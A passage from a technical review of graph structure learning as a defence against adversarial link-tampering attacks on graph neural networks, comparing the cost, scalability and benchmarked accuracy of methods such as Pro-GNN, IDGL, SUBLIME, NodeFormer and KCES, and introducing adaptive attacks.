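The last graph, ogbn-arxiv, is a citation network of computer-science papers with about 1.16 million links. A list of those links takes about 28 MB, at 12 bytes for each link in each direction. One copy of the matrix takes about 4,000 times as much, which is more than even a graphics card with 80 GB of memory can hold. Storing only half of a symmetric matrix would help a little, but doubling the number of nodes would still quadruple the memory.

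IDGL's shared similarity function has only a few thousand parameters, but in its basic form IDGL still computes a similarity for every pair of nodes. Training needs those values again to calculate the gradients.

Time grows in a similar way. To average one feature over neighbours, a GCN does one multiplication per nonzero entry of the adjacency matrix. Pubmed's 44,324 links give 88,648 such entries, and a full matrix has 389 million, about 4,400 times as many. Comparing the features of every pair takes still longer, because each comparison requires one multiplication for each of Pubmed's 500 features.

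The slowest operation is the full singular value decomposition in Pro-GNN's shrinkage step, whose running time grows with $n^3$. Pubmed has about eight times as many nodes as the main part of Cora, so each decomposition takes about 500 times as long. On ogbn-arxiv, it would take over 300,000 times as long as on Cora.

### Measured time and memory

In *OpenGSL*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured the running time and peak memory of thirteen structure learners on an 80 GB NVIDIA A800 card. Many took up to ten times as long as a GCN on Cora. Pro-GNN, the slowest, took 190 times as long, and CoGSL used up to 66 times as much memory.

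A run counted as failed if it ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours. On Questions, a network of 48,921 users of a question-answering site, nine of the thirteen methods failed. LDS completed a graph with 5,196 nodes but failed on every larger one. Pro-GNN completed a graph with 22,662 nodes but failed on one with 24,492. LDS probably fails on smaller graphs than Pro-GNN does because it must store the results of several training steps to differentiate through them.

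Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *GSLB*, ran a similar comparison on RTX 3090 and A100 cards. Eight of ten structure learners ran out of memory when given the citation links of ogbn-arxiv, and only SUBLIME and NodeFormer finished. When the methods had to build the graph from features alone, SLAPS and a related method, HES-GSL, finished too. NodeFormer's accuracy with the citation links was only 55.4 per cent, about the same as a feature-only network's and 15 points below a GCN's.

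Pro-GNN, CoGSL and STABLE ran out of memory on Pubmed in *GSLB*, but all three completed it in *OpenGSL*. Whether a method fits in memory therefore depends partly on the implementation and the hardware.

The most detailed figures for defences come from Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*. They ran several defences on Pubmed after Metattack had changed 10 per cent of the links. The times cover any preparation of the graph and 200 rounds of training, and KCES is their own method:

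| Method | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 2.3 s | 1.5 GB |
| GCN-Jaccard | 3.5 s | 1.5 GB |
| KCES | 6.4 s | 1.5 GB |
| GCN-SVD | 6.6 s | 6.3 GB |
| GNNGuard | 415 s | 9.7 GB |
| Pro-GNN | 7,340 s | 17.5 GB |

Pro-GNN took about two hours, roughly 3,200 times as long as the GCN. On Cora the ratio was 190, so Pro-GNN's running time relative to the GCN's rises steeply with the size of the graph. *GARNET*'s estimate was far higher, so these times vary a lot between set-ups. GCN-SVD needs only one singular value decomposition, while Pro-GNN repeats the operation throughout training.

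Pro-GNN's 17.5 GB equals about eleven copies of Pubmed's matrix, compared with four in the simple calculation. Training also has to hold the input matrix, a version scaled by node degrees and the factors of the decomposition. Eleven copies of the matrix for Questions would take over 100 GB, more than the A800 has, so it makes sense that Pro-GNN fails on that dataset.

### How much each shortcut stores

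Several methods avoid the full matrix. The table gives the number of values that each approach has to store for one learned graph, using typical settings, and whether it can still restore a link that an attacker deleted:

| Approach | Pubmed | ogbn-arxiv | Can it restore a deleted link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 389 million | 28.7 billion | yes |
| Existing links only | 44,324 | 1.2 million | no |
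| 50 candidates per node | 1.0 million | 8.5 million | if the pair is on the list |
| 500 anchor nodes | 9.9 million | 85 million | only through a shared anchor |
| Two factors of rank 50 | 2.0 million | 17 million | only as part of a larger pattern |
| Kernel with 50 random features | 2.0 million | 17 million | yes, but not as a separate entry |

### Existing links and candidate lists

Adjusting only the links in the input graph takes the least computation, because the work grows with the number of links. GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard both do this, and researchers have tested both under attack. A program that takes this approach can still be slow, as GNNGuard was at 415 seconds, if its implementation does far more work than the number of links requires.

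No such method can restore a deleted link, which matters most on graphs such as Polblogs, where Metattack deletes many links.

Ghanem and colleagues tried a compromise as a remedy for starved links, which also allows links between nodes up to $r$ steps apart in the input graph. With $r=2$, a defence can restore a deleted link only if its two ends still share a neighbour. Raising $r$ brings more deleted links within reach, but the number of allowed pairs and the memory required grow quickly. Every false link also shortens some paths, so the attacker can partly influence which pairs the method considers.

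GRCN, one of the methods in both benchmarks, can instead use a list of candidates for each node. It computes a representation of each node with a second GNN and predicts missing links from the similarities between these representations. According to Li and colleagues, its fast version computes all the similarities only in the first round of training, then keeps the $K$ most similar nodes for each node and updates only the similarities for those pairs. The first round still takes quadratic time, but a program can compute the matrix a few rows at a time and keep only the lists.

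A pair missing from the candidate list can never get a link. The fast version of GRCN chooses the candidates before the second GNN has learned anything, and because this GNN averages over the input graph, false links affect the choice. A list based on raw features would be safe from an attacker who can only change links, but it would miss true links between papers that use different words.

Li and colleagues tested GRCN against Metattack only on Cora, Citeseer and Polblogs. These graphs are small enough for the full matrix, so the results give little evidence of how much a fixed list reduces performance under attack.

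### Anchors and low-rank factors

IDGL, by Chen and colleagues, has a version for larger graphs that picks $m$ nodes at random as anchors and compares every node only with these. Information travels in two steps. Each anchor first takes a weighted average over the nodes similar to it, and each node then takes a weighted average over the anchors. Two nodes influence each other only if at least one anchor is similar to both.

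Suppose there is one anchor, and nodes 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 to it. The anchor averages the nodes with weights of 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, and every node receives this average. Node 3 therefore supplies 22 per cent of node 1's new representation, although the direct similarity between the two could be as low as 0.07. Comparing every pair and applying a threshold would have excluded that link. More anchors make the result more precise, but the method still can't set the weight of one pair without affecting others.

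The anchors can therefore reconnect two nodes whose link an attacker deleted, but they also connect both to every other node near the same anchor. Small groups may have no anchor. With 500 random anchors on Pubmed, a group of 100 papers has about an 8 per cent chance of containing none. Anchors also don't reduce the memory needed for the features. *NodeFormer* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that even with anchors, IDGL ran out of memory on Deezer, which has nearly 30,000 features per node, using a 16 GB card.

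Low-rank factorisation is similar but doesn't involve choosing particular nodes. It writes the learned graph as $S=UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ each have $n$ rows and $r$ columns. To average the features, the program computes $V^\top X$ and then multiplies $U$ by the result, so it never has to build $S$.

This low-rank form can fill in a missing link inside a dense community, because the link fits a pattern that many other links support. It loses links that fit no large pattern, and real graphs have many of these. The adjacency matrix of clean Cora has a rank of 2,192, so a rank of 50 leaves out a lot of detail. The low-rank form also makes some of Pro-GNN's other steps difficult, because shrinking individual entries or limiting them to the range from 0 to 1 requires building the full matrix again.

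In 2021, Xu, Xiang and colleagues introduced LRGNN, which uses low-rank information to speed up robust structure learning. Li and colleagues still class its complexity as quadratic, because it treats the entries of the adjacency matrix as free variables, and they did not test it. GCN-SVD is the low-rank defence with the most test results under attack. In the Pro-GNN experiments on Cora, it did worse than the feature-only baseline at a perturbation rate of 20 per cent or more.

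### NodeFormer: all pairs at linear cost

NodeFormer lets every node receive information from every other without computing the weights one by one. Suppose the weight of the link from node $v$ to node $u$ were a simple product, $a_u b_v$. The weighted sum for node $u$ would be

$$\sum_v a_u b_v x_v = a_u\sum_v b_v x_v$$

The sum on the right is the same for every $u$, so a program can compute it once and reuse it, which takes about $n$ steps instead of $n^2$.

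The weights in NodeFormer are not simple products. Each layer computes two vectors for every node, $q_u$ for receiving and $k_v$ for sending, and makes the weight proportional to $e^{q_u^\top k_v}$. Wu and colleagues approximate this exponential by an inner product $\phi(q_u)^\top\phi(k_v)$, where

$$\phi(x)=\frac{e^{-\|x\|^2/2}}{\sqrt m}\big[e^{w_1^\top x},\dots,e^{w_m^\top x}\big]$$

and $w_1,\dots,w_m$ are random vectors. Averaged over all possible random vectors, the approximation is exact. If $h_v$ is the information that node $v$ sends, the new representation of node $u$ is

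$$z_u=\frac{\phi(q_u)^\top\sum_v\phi(k_v)\,h_v^\top}{\phi(q_u)^\top\sum_v\phi(k_v)}$$

Both sums are again the same for every $u$.

Training also adds random noise, much like VGCN's softened draws, to favour a few links over a faint connection to everything. The noise has one value for each sending node, shared by all the nodes that receive from it. Separate noise for every pair would make the computation quadratic again, because the sums would no longer be the same for every $u$.

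Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the approximation that doesn't depend on the number of nodes. It is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{6r/\tau}}{m\,\epsilon}}$$

where $r$ is the greatest length of the vectors, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the bound fails. In the experiments $\tau$ was 0.25. For vectors of length 1, the exponential is then $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, so $m$ would have to be many billions before the bound guaranteed a small error. The case for the approximation therefore rests on the experiments.

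On a collection of nearly 10,000 newsgroup posts, NodeFormer cut training time by up to 93 per cent and memory use by up to 76 per cent compared with LDS. Compared with the anchor version of IDGL, the reductions were up to 62 and 81 per cent. Wu and colleagues also trained NodeFormer on Amazon2M, a network of two million products, using about 4 GB of memory.

For Amazon2M, the method splits the product nodes into random batches of 100,000 and learns links only within each batch. Any two nodes share a batch in about one round in 20, so the method can score every pair over time, but not all at once.

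As a defence, NodeFormer has two weaknesses. When an input graph is available, each layer adds all the graph's links back with the same trainable weight, so lowering that weight would weaken false links and true ones equally. The training loss also rewards the model for assigning high probability to the input links, including those an attacker inserted. Pro-GNN's penalties are also impractical to apply, because the program never builds the matrix they act on, although it can look up the weight of any single pair with little computation.

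There is good evidence that *NodeFormer* scales, but its robustness is largely untested. Its main experiments include no attack, and Li and colleagues left the method out of their Metattack tests.

### Defences tested on large graphs

Metattack also needs memory for $n^2$ values, because it computes a gradient for every entry of the adjacency matrix. *RGDM* (2026), which presents a defence called the Robust Graph Diffusion Model, reports that neither Metattack nor Nettack scales to ogbn-arxiv or to Reddit, a large social network. It instead uses an improved version of DICE, an attack that removes links within classes and adds links between them. At a perturbation rate of 10 per cent on ogbn-arxiv, the defence improved on a GCN by 2.25 per cent. The basic form of DICE does much less damage than Metattack on small graphs, so this test is milder than the usual ones.

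Jia and colleagues used PRBCD, a gradient-based attack built for large graphs. Their defence, KCES, only deletes links, and it does so before training. It scores each link by how much its removal changes a quantity that appears in a bound on the classifier's error:

$$\frac{2\,y^\top H^{-1}y}{n},\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}\,(\pi-\arccos s_{ij})}{2\pi}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the features of nodes $i$ and $j$ after averaging over neighbours, and $y$ contains a number for each node's class. KCES groups the nodes by their averaged features and uses these groups as the classes instead of the true labels.

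For example, suppose the averaged features of two nodes have a similarity of 0.9. The formula gives 2.3 if the nodes are in the same class, with $y=(1,1)$, and 17.5 if they are in different classes, with $y=(1,-1)$. The quantity is high when nodes from different classes have similar features. A false link between such nodes makes their features more similar by mixing them, so removing the link should change the quantity a lot.

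The score ignores the direction of the change, so a true link can also score high if removing it would raise the quantity. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that high-scoring links on a clean graph are not necessarily harmful. On attacked versions of Cora and Pubmed, however, removing the highest-scoring links preserved or improved accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring ones sharply reduced it. KCES uses validation accuracy to set the share of links to remove, between 10 and 90 per cent.

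KCES finishes Pubmed in 6.4 seconds because it uses only the part of the graph around each link and updates the inverse instead of recomputing it. Recomputing the whole matrix $H$ for every link would be slower than Pro-GNN.

On ogbn-arxiv, where Pro-GNN ran out of memory, KCES was 69.3 per cent accurate on the clean graph and 58.6 per cent accurate after PRBCD had changed 10 per cent of the links. The feature-only network in *GSLB* scored 55.2 per cent on the same dataset. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, but the attack seems to have removed most of the benefit of using the citations, even with the defence in place.

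KCES cannot restore deleted links. SUBLIME and NodeFormer can add links and finished running on ogbn-arxiv, but neither benchmark reports attack results for them on a graph that large. The Metattack tests by Zhou and colleagues and by Li and colleagues used graphs with at most 3,327 nodes.

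## What independent comparisons found

Most of the accuracies so far come from researchers testing their own methods. Two benchmarks from 2023 reran many of the methods under the same conditions. OpenGSL, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 13 methods and 10 datasets. GSLB, by Li and colleagues, covers 16 methods and 20 datasets, although only 12 of the methods and nine of the datasets are for classifying nodes in a graph with one type of node and one type of link.

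### Splits and tuning

Zhou and colleagues split Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed as Kipf and Welling did, with 20 labelled nodes per class. Li and colleagues say only that their split is standard, but their GCN scores are within half a point of those in OpenGSL, so they probably used the same split. Both benchmarks average ten runs.

The comparisons differ mainly in tuning. Zhou and colleagues gave every method the same search budget on each dataset and used Bayesian search, which picks the next settings to try from the results of earlier ones. They tuned the settings that the original publications and code left open. These included seven settings specific to SLAPS but only one specific to Pro-GNN, the learning rate for the graph. Pro-GNN's four penalty weights do not appear in the published search ranges. Li and colleagues describe a search only for a method that classifies whole graphs.

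### Accuracy on clean graphs

In OpenGSL, only IDGL, GRCN and SUBLIME beat the GCN on all three citation networks. The best scores were 84.6 per cent on Cora (GRCN), 75.2 on Citeseer (LDS) and 82.8 on Pubmed (IDGL), 2.7 to 3.8 points above the GCN. Pro-GNN scored 80.3 per cent on Cora, below the GCN's 82.0, but beat the GCN by 0.4 points on Pubmed.

The results were much worse on two datasets with unbalanced classes. Zhou and colleagues scored these by ROC AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random node of one class above a random node of the other. Guessing gives 50 per cent. On Questions, where 97 per cent of the users belong to one class, the GCN scored 75.8. All four structure learners that finished did worse, and IDGL scored exactly 50.

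Minesweeper is an artificial dataset based on the computer game. Its nodes are the squares of a 100-by-100 grid, links join adjacent squares, and the task is to find the mines. The GCN scored 78.3, Pro-GNN 51.4, IDGL 50.0 and SUBLIME 49.9. Only GEN, which fits a model of communities to the graph, beat the GCN, scoring 79.6.

Zhou and colleagues blame the class imbalance, but the features are probably a problem too. Each square's features give the number of mines around it, but this count is hidden for half the squares. Two squares with the same count can be far apart, and one may hold a mine while the other doesn't, so linking similar squares mixes information from unrelated parts of the grid. The benchmark also lists Minesweeper as homophilous because 68 per cent of its links join squares of the same class. But mines are placed at random on 20 per cent of the squares, so chance alone would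 give $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$.

### Why the same method gets different scores

The two benchmarks mostly agree on clean Cora, but STABLE's scores differ by three points. The last column comes from the attack tests in GSLB, before any links were changed:

| Method | OpenGSL | GSLB | GSLB, attack tests at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.0 | 81.5 | 83.7 |
| IDGL | 84.2 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| GRCN | 84.6 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
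| SUBLIME | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.8 |
| STABLE | 83.3 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| Pro-GNN | 80.3 | 80.3 | 84.5 |

Random variation between runs can't explain the difference for STABLE. Its standard deviation was 0.9 points in one benchmark and 0.7 in the other, so with ten runs each, chance should make the two averages differ by only a few tenths of a point. Neither benchmark explains the gap, but tuning is the most likely cause, because OpenGSL searched over STABLE's similarity threshold and number of neighbours, while GSLB describes no such search. STABLE also scored about two points higher on Citeseer in OpenGSL.

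GSLB's results conflict on whether Pro-GNN helps on a clean graph. Pro-GNN is 1.2 points below the GCN in the main results but 0.8 points above it in the attack tests. The attack tests use only the largest connected part of Cora, and probably more labels, since earlier attack studies trained on 10 per cent of the nodes.

A new method's reported lead of one or two points is weak evidence that it is better, especially if its inventors tuned it and ran the competing methods with default settings. Repeating the runs doesn't solve this, because a small standard deviation shows only that the results are stable for a particular set-up.

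### Results under Metattack

Zhou and colleagues used Metattack to alter the graphs, targeting an undefended GCN, and then trained every method on the altered graphs. On Cora and Citeseer, most structure learners lost accuracy more slowly than the GCN, and SUBLIME did very well. They reported these results only as curves.

Li and colleagues give numbers. They do not name the model they used to compute the attack, and they describe no changes tailored to individual defences, so this test also appears to be non-adaptive. The table includes SimPGCN, a defence that averages over a fixed graph of similar nodes as well as the input graph:

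| Dataset | Rate | GCN | GCN-Jaccard | SimPGCN | IDGL | GRCN | Pro-GNN | STABLE | SUBLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 5% | 80.6 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| Cora | 10% | 74.4 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 72.6 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| Cora | 15% | 65.2 | 77.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 65.7 | 79.7 | 79.3 |
| Cora | 20% | 62.0 | 70.7 | 69.1 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 61.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 |
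| Citeseer | 5% | 72.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 74.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| Citeseer | 20% | 57.5 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 61.2 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Polblogs | 5% | 80.6 | 78.2 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 89.4 | 93.2 |
| Polblogs | 20% | 68.2 | 69.2 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.4 | 92.6 |

At a perturbation rate of 20 per cent, STABLE and SUBLIME, which learn the graph without labels, were the two most accurate methods on all three datasets. Under the lightest attack, however, IDGL was the most accurate on Cora and GRCN on the other two datasets, and SUBLIME was slightly less accurate than the undefended GCN on Cora.

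Li and colleagues suggest that methods like STABLE and SUBLIME do well because they avoid unreliable training signals from labels. This fits the earlier result that the classifier loss helped Pro-GNN less as the attack grew stronger. But the two methods also differ from the others in how they compare nodes and alter graphs during training, so the test can't isolate the effect of leaving out labels.

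Pro-GNN did far worse in GSLB than in its original experiments, where it beat the GCN by almost 14 points on Cora at a 20 per cent tampering rate. In GSLB it scored 61.1 per cent on Cora at that rate, slightly below the GCN, and the two were level at 57.5 per cent on Citeseer. It kept a clear lead only on Polblogs. Different settings may explain much of the gap, because Pro-GNN is so sensitive to its penalty weights. A defender who runs it without careful tuning may get no protection.

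GSLB's attack tests do not include a baseline that uses only node features and ignores the links. In the Pro-GNN experiments, which also used the largest connected part of each graph, this baseline scored 62.1 per cent on Cora and 63.8 per cent on Citeseer. If it would score about the same in GSLB's tests, then at the 20 per cent attack level Pro-GNN did worse than the baseline on both datasets, and IDGL did worse on Citeseer.

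Some scores rise when the attack gets stronger. GCN-Jaccard gained 1.2 points on Cora as the attack rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, and STABLE gained 3.1 on Citeseer between 5 and 10 per cent. More false links should not help, so either the settings changed between rates or some attacked graphs happened to suit some methods. Differences of two or three points in this table therefore mean little, but SUBLIME and STABLE lead by at least 13 points on Polblogs at 20 per cent.

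### Random links, few labels and masked features

Li and colleagues also added or removed random links on Cora and Citeseer, up to 90 per cent of the original number. The structure learners were generally more stable than the GCN. GRCN coped well with deletions but was only slightly better than the GCN when links were added, which is a drawback against Metattack. Li and colleagues present STABLE as a contrast to GRCN but describe the same pattern for both, so it is unclear whether STABLE handles additions or deletions better. In OpenGSL, which tested only added links, SUBLIME again did very well.

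With fewer labels per class, GRCN, IDGL and SUBLIME were more accurate on clean graphs than two methods designed for scarce labels. This is surprising for GRCN and IDGL because they learn the graph partly from labels, though computing links with shared functions may help them. Li and colleagues instead suggest that label information spreads more easily because the learned graphs are denser and have clearer boundaries between communities.

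Another test replaced some of the features with zeros. On some datasets this hurt accuracy more than changing the same proportion of links. Most structure learners still performed well, and Pro-GNN was among the more stable because it relies less on comparing pairs of nodes. Randomly replacing features with zeros is a milder test than having an attacker edit them.

### Heterophilous graphs and fixed graphs

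Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin are small networks of university web pages, with at most 251 nodes each. Actor links actors whose names appear on the same Wikipedia pages. At most 22 per cent of the links in these graphs join nodes of the same class, and Li and colleagues found that structure learning often helped there. Their clean accuracies also show how much of the benefit a simpler method would give:

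| Dataset | Features only | GCN, input graph | SUBLIME, input graph | GCN, fixed nearest-neighbour graph | SUBLIME, no input graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 58.6 | 81.5 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 72.7 |
| Citeseer | 59.5 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 68.3 | 72.6 |
| Pubmed | 73.0 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| Cornell | 71.4 | 47.8 | 70.5 | 75.1 | 72.4 |
| Texas | 80.3 | 57.8 | 77.0 | 76.0 | 75.5 |
| Wisconsin | 84.7 | 57.5 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 82.1 |
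| Actor | 35.5 | 30.0 | 33.6 | 33.0 | 32.2 |

On the four heterophilous graphs, SUBLIME beat the GCN by 3.6 to 22.7 points, but the feature-only network did better still, and it also beat every structure learner that used the input graph. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from relying less on links that mislead a GCN, and a defender could get that much by ignoring the links. A fixed nearest-neighbour graph did about as well as a learned one, or better.

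The results were different on the citation networks. Without the citations, SUBLIME beat a GCN on the fixed nearest-neighbour graph by 4.3 to 6.6 points, much as Liu and colleagues had reported. On these networks, learning the graph worked better than simply linking similar papers.

Not every graph learner provides this benefit. Li and colleagues gave Pro-GNN the nearest-neighbour graph as its input and compared it with a GCN that used the same graph unchanged. Pro-GNN scored 67.1 per cent on Cora, one point above the GCN, and 64.6 per cent on Citeseer, almost four points below it.

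The fixed graph also needs tuning, because a badly built one makes any learned graph look good by comparison. In OpenGSL, a GCN on a nearest-neighbour graph of Cora scored only 54.8 per cent, while a GCN with no links scored 59.0 per cent in the same tests. The nearest-neighbour score was 11 points higher in GSLB.

SUBLIME's results on Citeseer suggest that it also relies heavily on features when the graph is under attack. Its accuracy stayed between 72.6 and 73.9 per cent at every perturbation rate, and it scored 72.6 without any citations. The two experiments probably used different splits, but SUBLIME could have been this robust while making little use of the citations. Features can't explain its results on Polblogs, which has none. SUBLIME stayed above 92 per cent there, so it must have recovered the two political groups from the attacked links.

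### Better accuracy without structure learning

Zhou and colleagues tested other heterophilous graphs, including BlogCatalog, a network of bloggers, where SUBLIME scored 95.3 per cent and the GCN 76.1. A GCN without links scored 85.1, so removing the links accounts for nine of the 19 points between them. They also tried APPNP, a GNN that mixes each node's own prediction back in at every averaging step, which limits the neighbours' influence. APPNP scored 93.7 on the unmodified graph, so changing the classifier was almost as effective as learning a new graph. On Flickr, a photo-sharing network, the GCN scored 61.6 per cent, APPNP 83.6 and SUBLIME 88.7, so learning the graph had a clearer benefit there.

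Two datasets show the opposite problem. Roman-empire links words in a Wikipedia article by word order and grammar, and the task is to predict each word's role in the sentence. Its homophily is 0.05, yet the GCN scored 70.4 per cent with the links and 66.0 without them. Links between different classes can still be informative if, say, one type of word usually follows another. Every structure learner that finished scored lower than the GCN without links. On Wiki-cooc, which links words that often appear together, the GCN scored 92.0 and no structure learner scored higher.

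Zhou and colleagues trained new models on the finished graphs to test them separately from the classifiers they were learned with. On Cora, a new GCN on Pro-GNN's graph scored 82.6 per cent, while Pro-GNN itself scored 80.3. The graph was slightly better than the original citations, and Pro-GNN's own classifier caused the loss of accuracy. Label propagation, which spreads known labels along links and ignores features, improved from 60.3 per cent on the citations to 75.9 on Pro-GNN's graph and 81.0 on GEN's. Part of that gain comes from the features, because Pro-GNN and GEN used them to choose the links.

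### Is a more homophilous graph better?

A common aim in structure learning is to raise homophily. Zhou and colleagues compared the homophily of several learned graphs with the accuracy they gave. A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy rises exactly in line with homophily, and −1 that it falls:

| Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Flickr | 0.87 |
| BlogCatalog | 0.86 |
| Pubmed | 0.62 |
| Minesweeper | 0.50 |
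| Cora | 0.29 |
| Amazon-ratings | −0.11 |
| Roman-empire | −0.25 |
| Citeseer | −0.50 |
| Wiki-cooc | −0.84 |

Independent comparisons found that homophily is not a reliable guide. The individual numbers are uncertain because each comes from comparing only a few graphs, such as the four learned graphs and the original for Minesweeper and Wiki-cooc. But Roman-empire gives an independent reason to doubt the aim of increasing homophily, since doing so removes the grammatical patterns that the GCN uses.

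Li and colleagues measured homophily too, and found it lower in every learned graph on Cora than in the citation graph, which scored 0.81. GRCN's graph scored 0.59, Pro-GNN's 0.20, and IDGL's and SUBLIME's both 0.18. These numbers are misleading because the measure counts a very weak link as much as a strong one. IDGL's and SUBLIME's graphs linked every pair of papers, so their 0.18 is the share of all pairs that belong to the same class. A measure that weights each link by its strength would better reflect what the classifier averages.

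### Newer comparisons

A 2026 comparison by Cui, Wu and colleagues, in *GJDNet*, includes GraphReshape, a structure learner that, like Pro-GNN, trains the graph with the classifier. The attack, called Min-Max, changes links anywhere in the graph to raise the classification loss. With 25 per cent of the links changed, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Dataset | GCN | GraphReshape | SimPGCN | GJDNet |
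|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 73.9 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 77.7 |
| Citeseer | 67.7 | 67.9 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Pubmed | 62.5 | 62.8 | 77.1 | 68.0 |
| Amazon Photo | 64.5 | 66.6 | 69.3 | 74.9 |

GraphReshape was barely better than the undefended GCN on the three citation networks. SimPGCN, which uses a fixed graph of similar nodes, beat GraphReshape on all four datasets, including by 14 points on Pubmed. In GSLB's Metattack tests at 20 per cent, SimPGCN also beat Pro-GNN on Cora and Citeseer but did worse than STABLE and SUBLIME. So far, joint training has shown no consistent advantage over a fixed graph of similar nodes when the input graph is heavily attacked.

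GJDNet is Cui and colleagues' own method. It divides each node's features into several groups and filters neighbours separately for each group. Its lead warrants some caution, because they used the same learning rate, dropout and number of training rounds for every method and describe a search over special settings only for GJDNet.

The comparison also lacks a feature-only baseline, which matters most on Pubmed. In the Pro-GNN experiments, a classifier using only node features reached 84.1 per cent accuracy on that dataset, seven points more than SimPGCN's score under this attack and 16 more than GJDNet's. The GCN's clean accuracy was similar in the two studies, at 87.2 and 85.9 per cent, so the difference is unlikely to come from the split alone. A defender who expected this attack on Pubmed would do better to ignore the links and classify nodes by their features.

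### Tuning and the choice of targets

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* examines how much the evaluation affects reported robustness. It covers more than 453,000 experiments on targeted attacks, using five random splits with three runs on each. It tunes both the attacked model and the attacker's stand-in model on clean data, using only the training and validation nodes.

The new benchmark also changes which nodes the attacker targets. Most earlier studies followed Nettack in choosing ten nodes that the model classifies most confidently, ten that it barely gets right and 20 at random. This may leave out many well-connected nodes, which are harder to attack, and so exaggerate the damage. The new benchmark uses 50 correctly classified targets, including the ten with the most links and the ten with the fewest. According to its results, which nodes are targeted and how the attacked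 model is trained can completely distort a comparison between attacks.

As a check, the benchmark includes a crude attack that picks false neighbours by their features and number of links, without training a model. When one link per target was changed on Cora and the model was then retrained, the GCN misclassified 33.5 per cent of the targets under Nettack and 15.5 per cent under the crude attack. For GNNGuard, the figures were 7.5 and 6.9 per cent. GNNGuard resisted both attacks, but Nettack was barely more effective against it than the crude attack, which does no optimisation. Nettack was again not adapted to the defence.

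Choosing settings on the test nodes makes small gains even less reliable. Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, removed the 20 per cent of Citeseer's links that a spectral score marked as least stable, and reported the highest test accuracy reached during training. Pruning lowered clean accuracy from 68.4 to 66.2 per cent. Under the strongest attack, which added false links after training, the unpruned GCN scored 66.2 per cent and the pruned one 66.3. The pruned model was more stable under attack only because pruning had already lowered its accuracy by as much as the attack lowered the unpruned model's.

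## Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence

Most of the tests so far used graphs altered to mislead an undefended GCN. An attacker who knows that the target uses Pro-GNN or GCN-Jaccard can choose different links to tamper with, so accuracy in those tests may overstate how well the defences work.

### Why a test gives only an upper bound

Suppose an attacker may change up to $\Delta$ links. A model's robustness at that budget is its accuracy on the worst graph the attacker can produce:

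$$r(\Delta)=\min_{A'\in\mathcal B_\Delta(A)}\mathrm{acc}(A')$$

Here $\mathcal B_\Delta(A)$ contains every graph that differs from the clean graph $A$ in at most $\Delta$ links, which is far too many to check. An attack finds one of these graphs, and accuracy on it can't be lower than the minimum over the set. Every attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, though the bound is loose if the attack is weak.

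Non-adaptive attacks are weak because they tend to choose the kind of link that the defence removes. If we ignore the nuclear norm, the classifier loss and the degree scaling, the formula for single entries of Pro-GNN's learned graph gives a link a weight of $1-\alpha/2-\lambda\|x_i-x_j\|^2/4$. For yes-or-no features, the squared distance is the number of features in which the two nodes differ. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a false link between papers that differ in 30 words keeps a weight of 0.15. One between papers that differ in only 8 words keeps 0.70, which is more than the 0.60 of a true link between papers that differ in 12. An attacker who knows about the defence therefore has a reason to avoid links that Pro-GNN would weaken, which someone attacking an undefended GCN does not have.

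Attacks designed with knowledge of the defence had earlier defeated defences for image classifiers. Carlini and Wagner circumvented ten methods for detecting attacks, and Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues ran a similar test on GNN defences in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*

### Seven defences under attack

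Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, picked seven to attack, usually the most cited in each category. The seven were GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, RGCN, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. GRAND trains on copies of the features with random parts removed and rewards consistent predictions across them. Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbours with a smooth approximation of the median.

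Mujkanovic and colleagues ran their tests on two citation graphs, a version of Cora-ML with 2,485 papers and 5,069 links and a version of Citeseer with 2,110 papers and 3,668 links. They used five random splits, each with 10 per cent of the nodes for training, 10 for validation and 80 for testing, as in the Pro-GNN experiments. They tested every defence against poisoning and evasion, and against global and targeted attacks. Global attacks could change up to 15 per cent of the links. For targeted attacks, they chose 120 nodes per split with between 1 and 25 links, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the node had links.

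At each budget, they kept the result of the most damaging attack. For comparison, they also ran attacks against an ordinary GCN and tested the defences on the altered graphs. The global version of this non-adaptive test again used the strongest of several attacks, so it was probably somewhat harder than the tests in most earlier studies.

Many of the defences did badly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that improved robustness to the adaptive attacks without lowering clean accuracy. They tuned the GCN in the same way. Poor settings are therefore unlikely to explain the results.

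### A score that stops at the feature-only baseline

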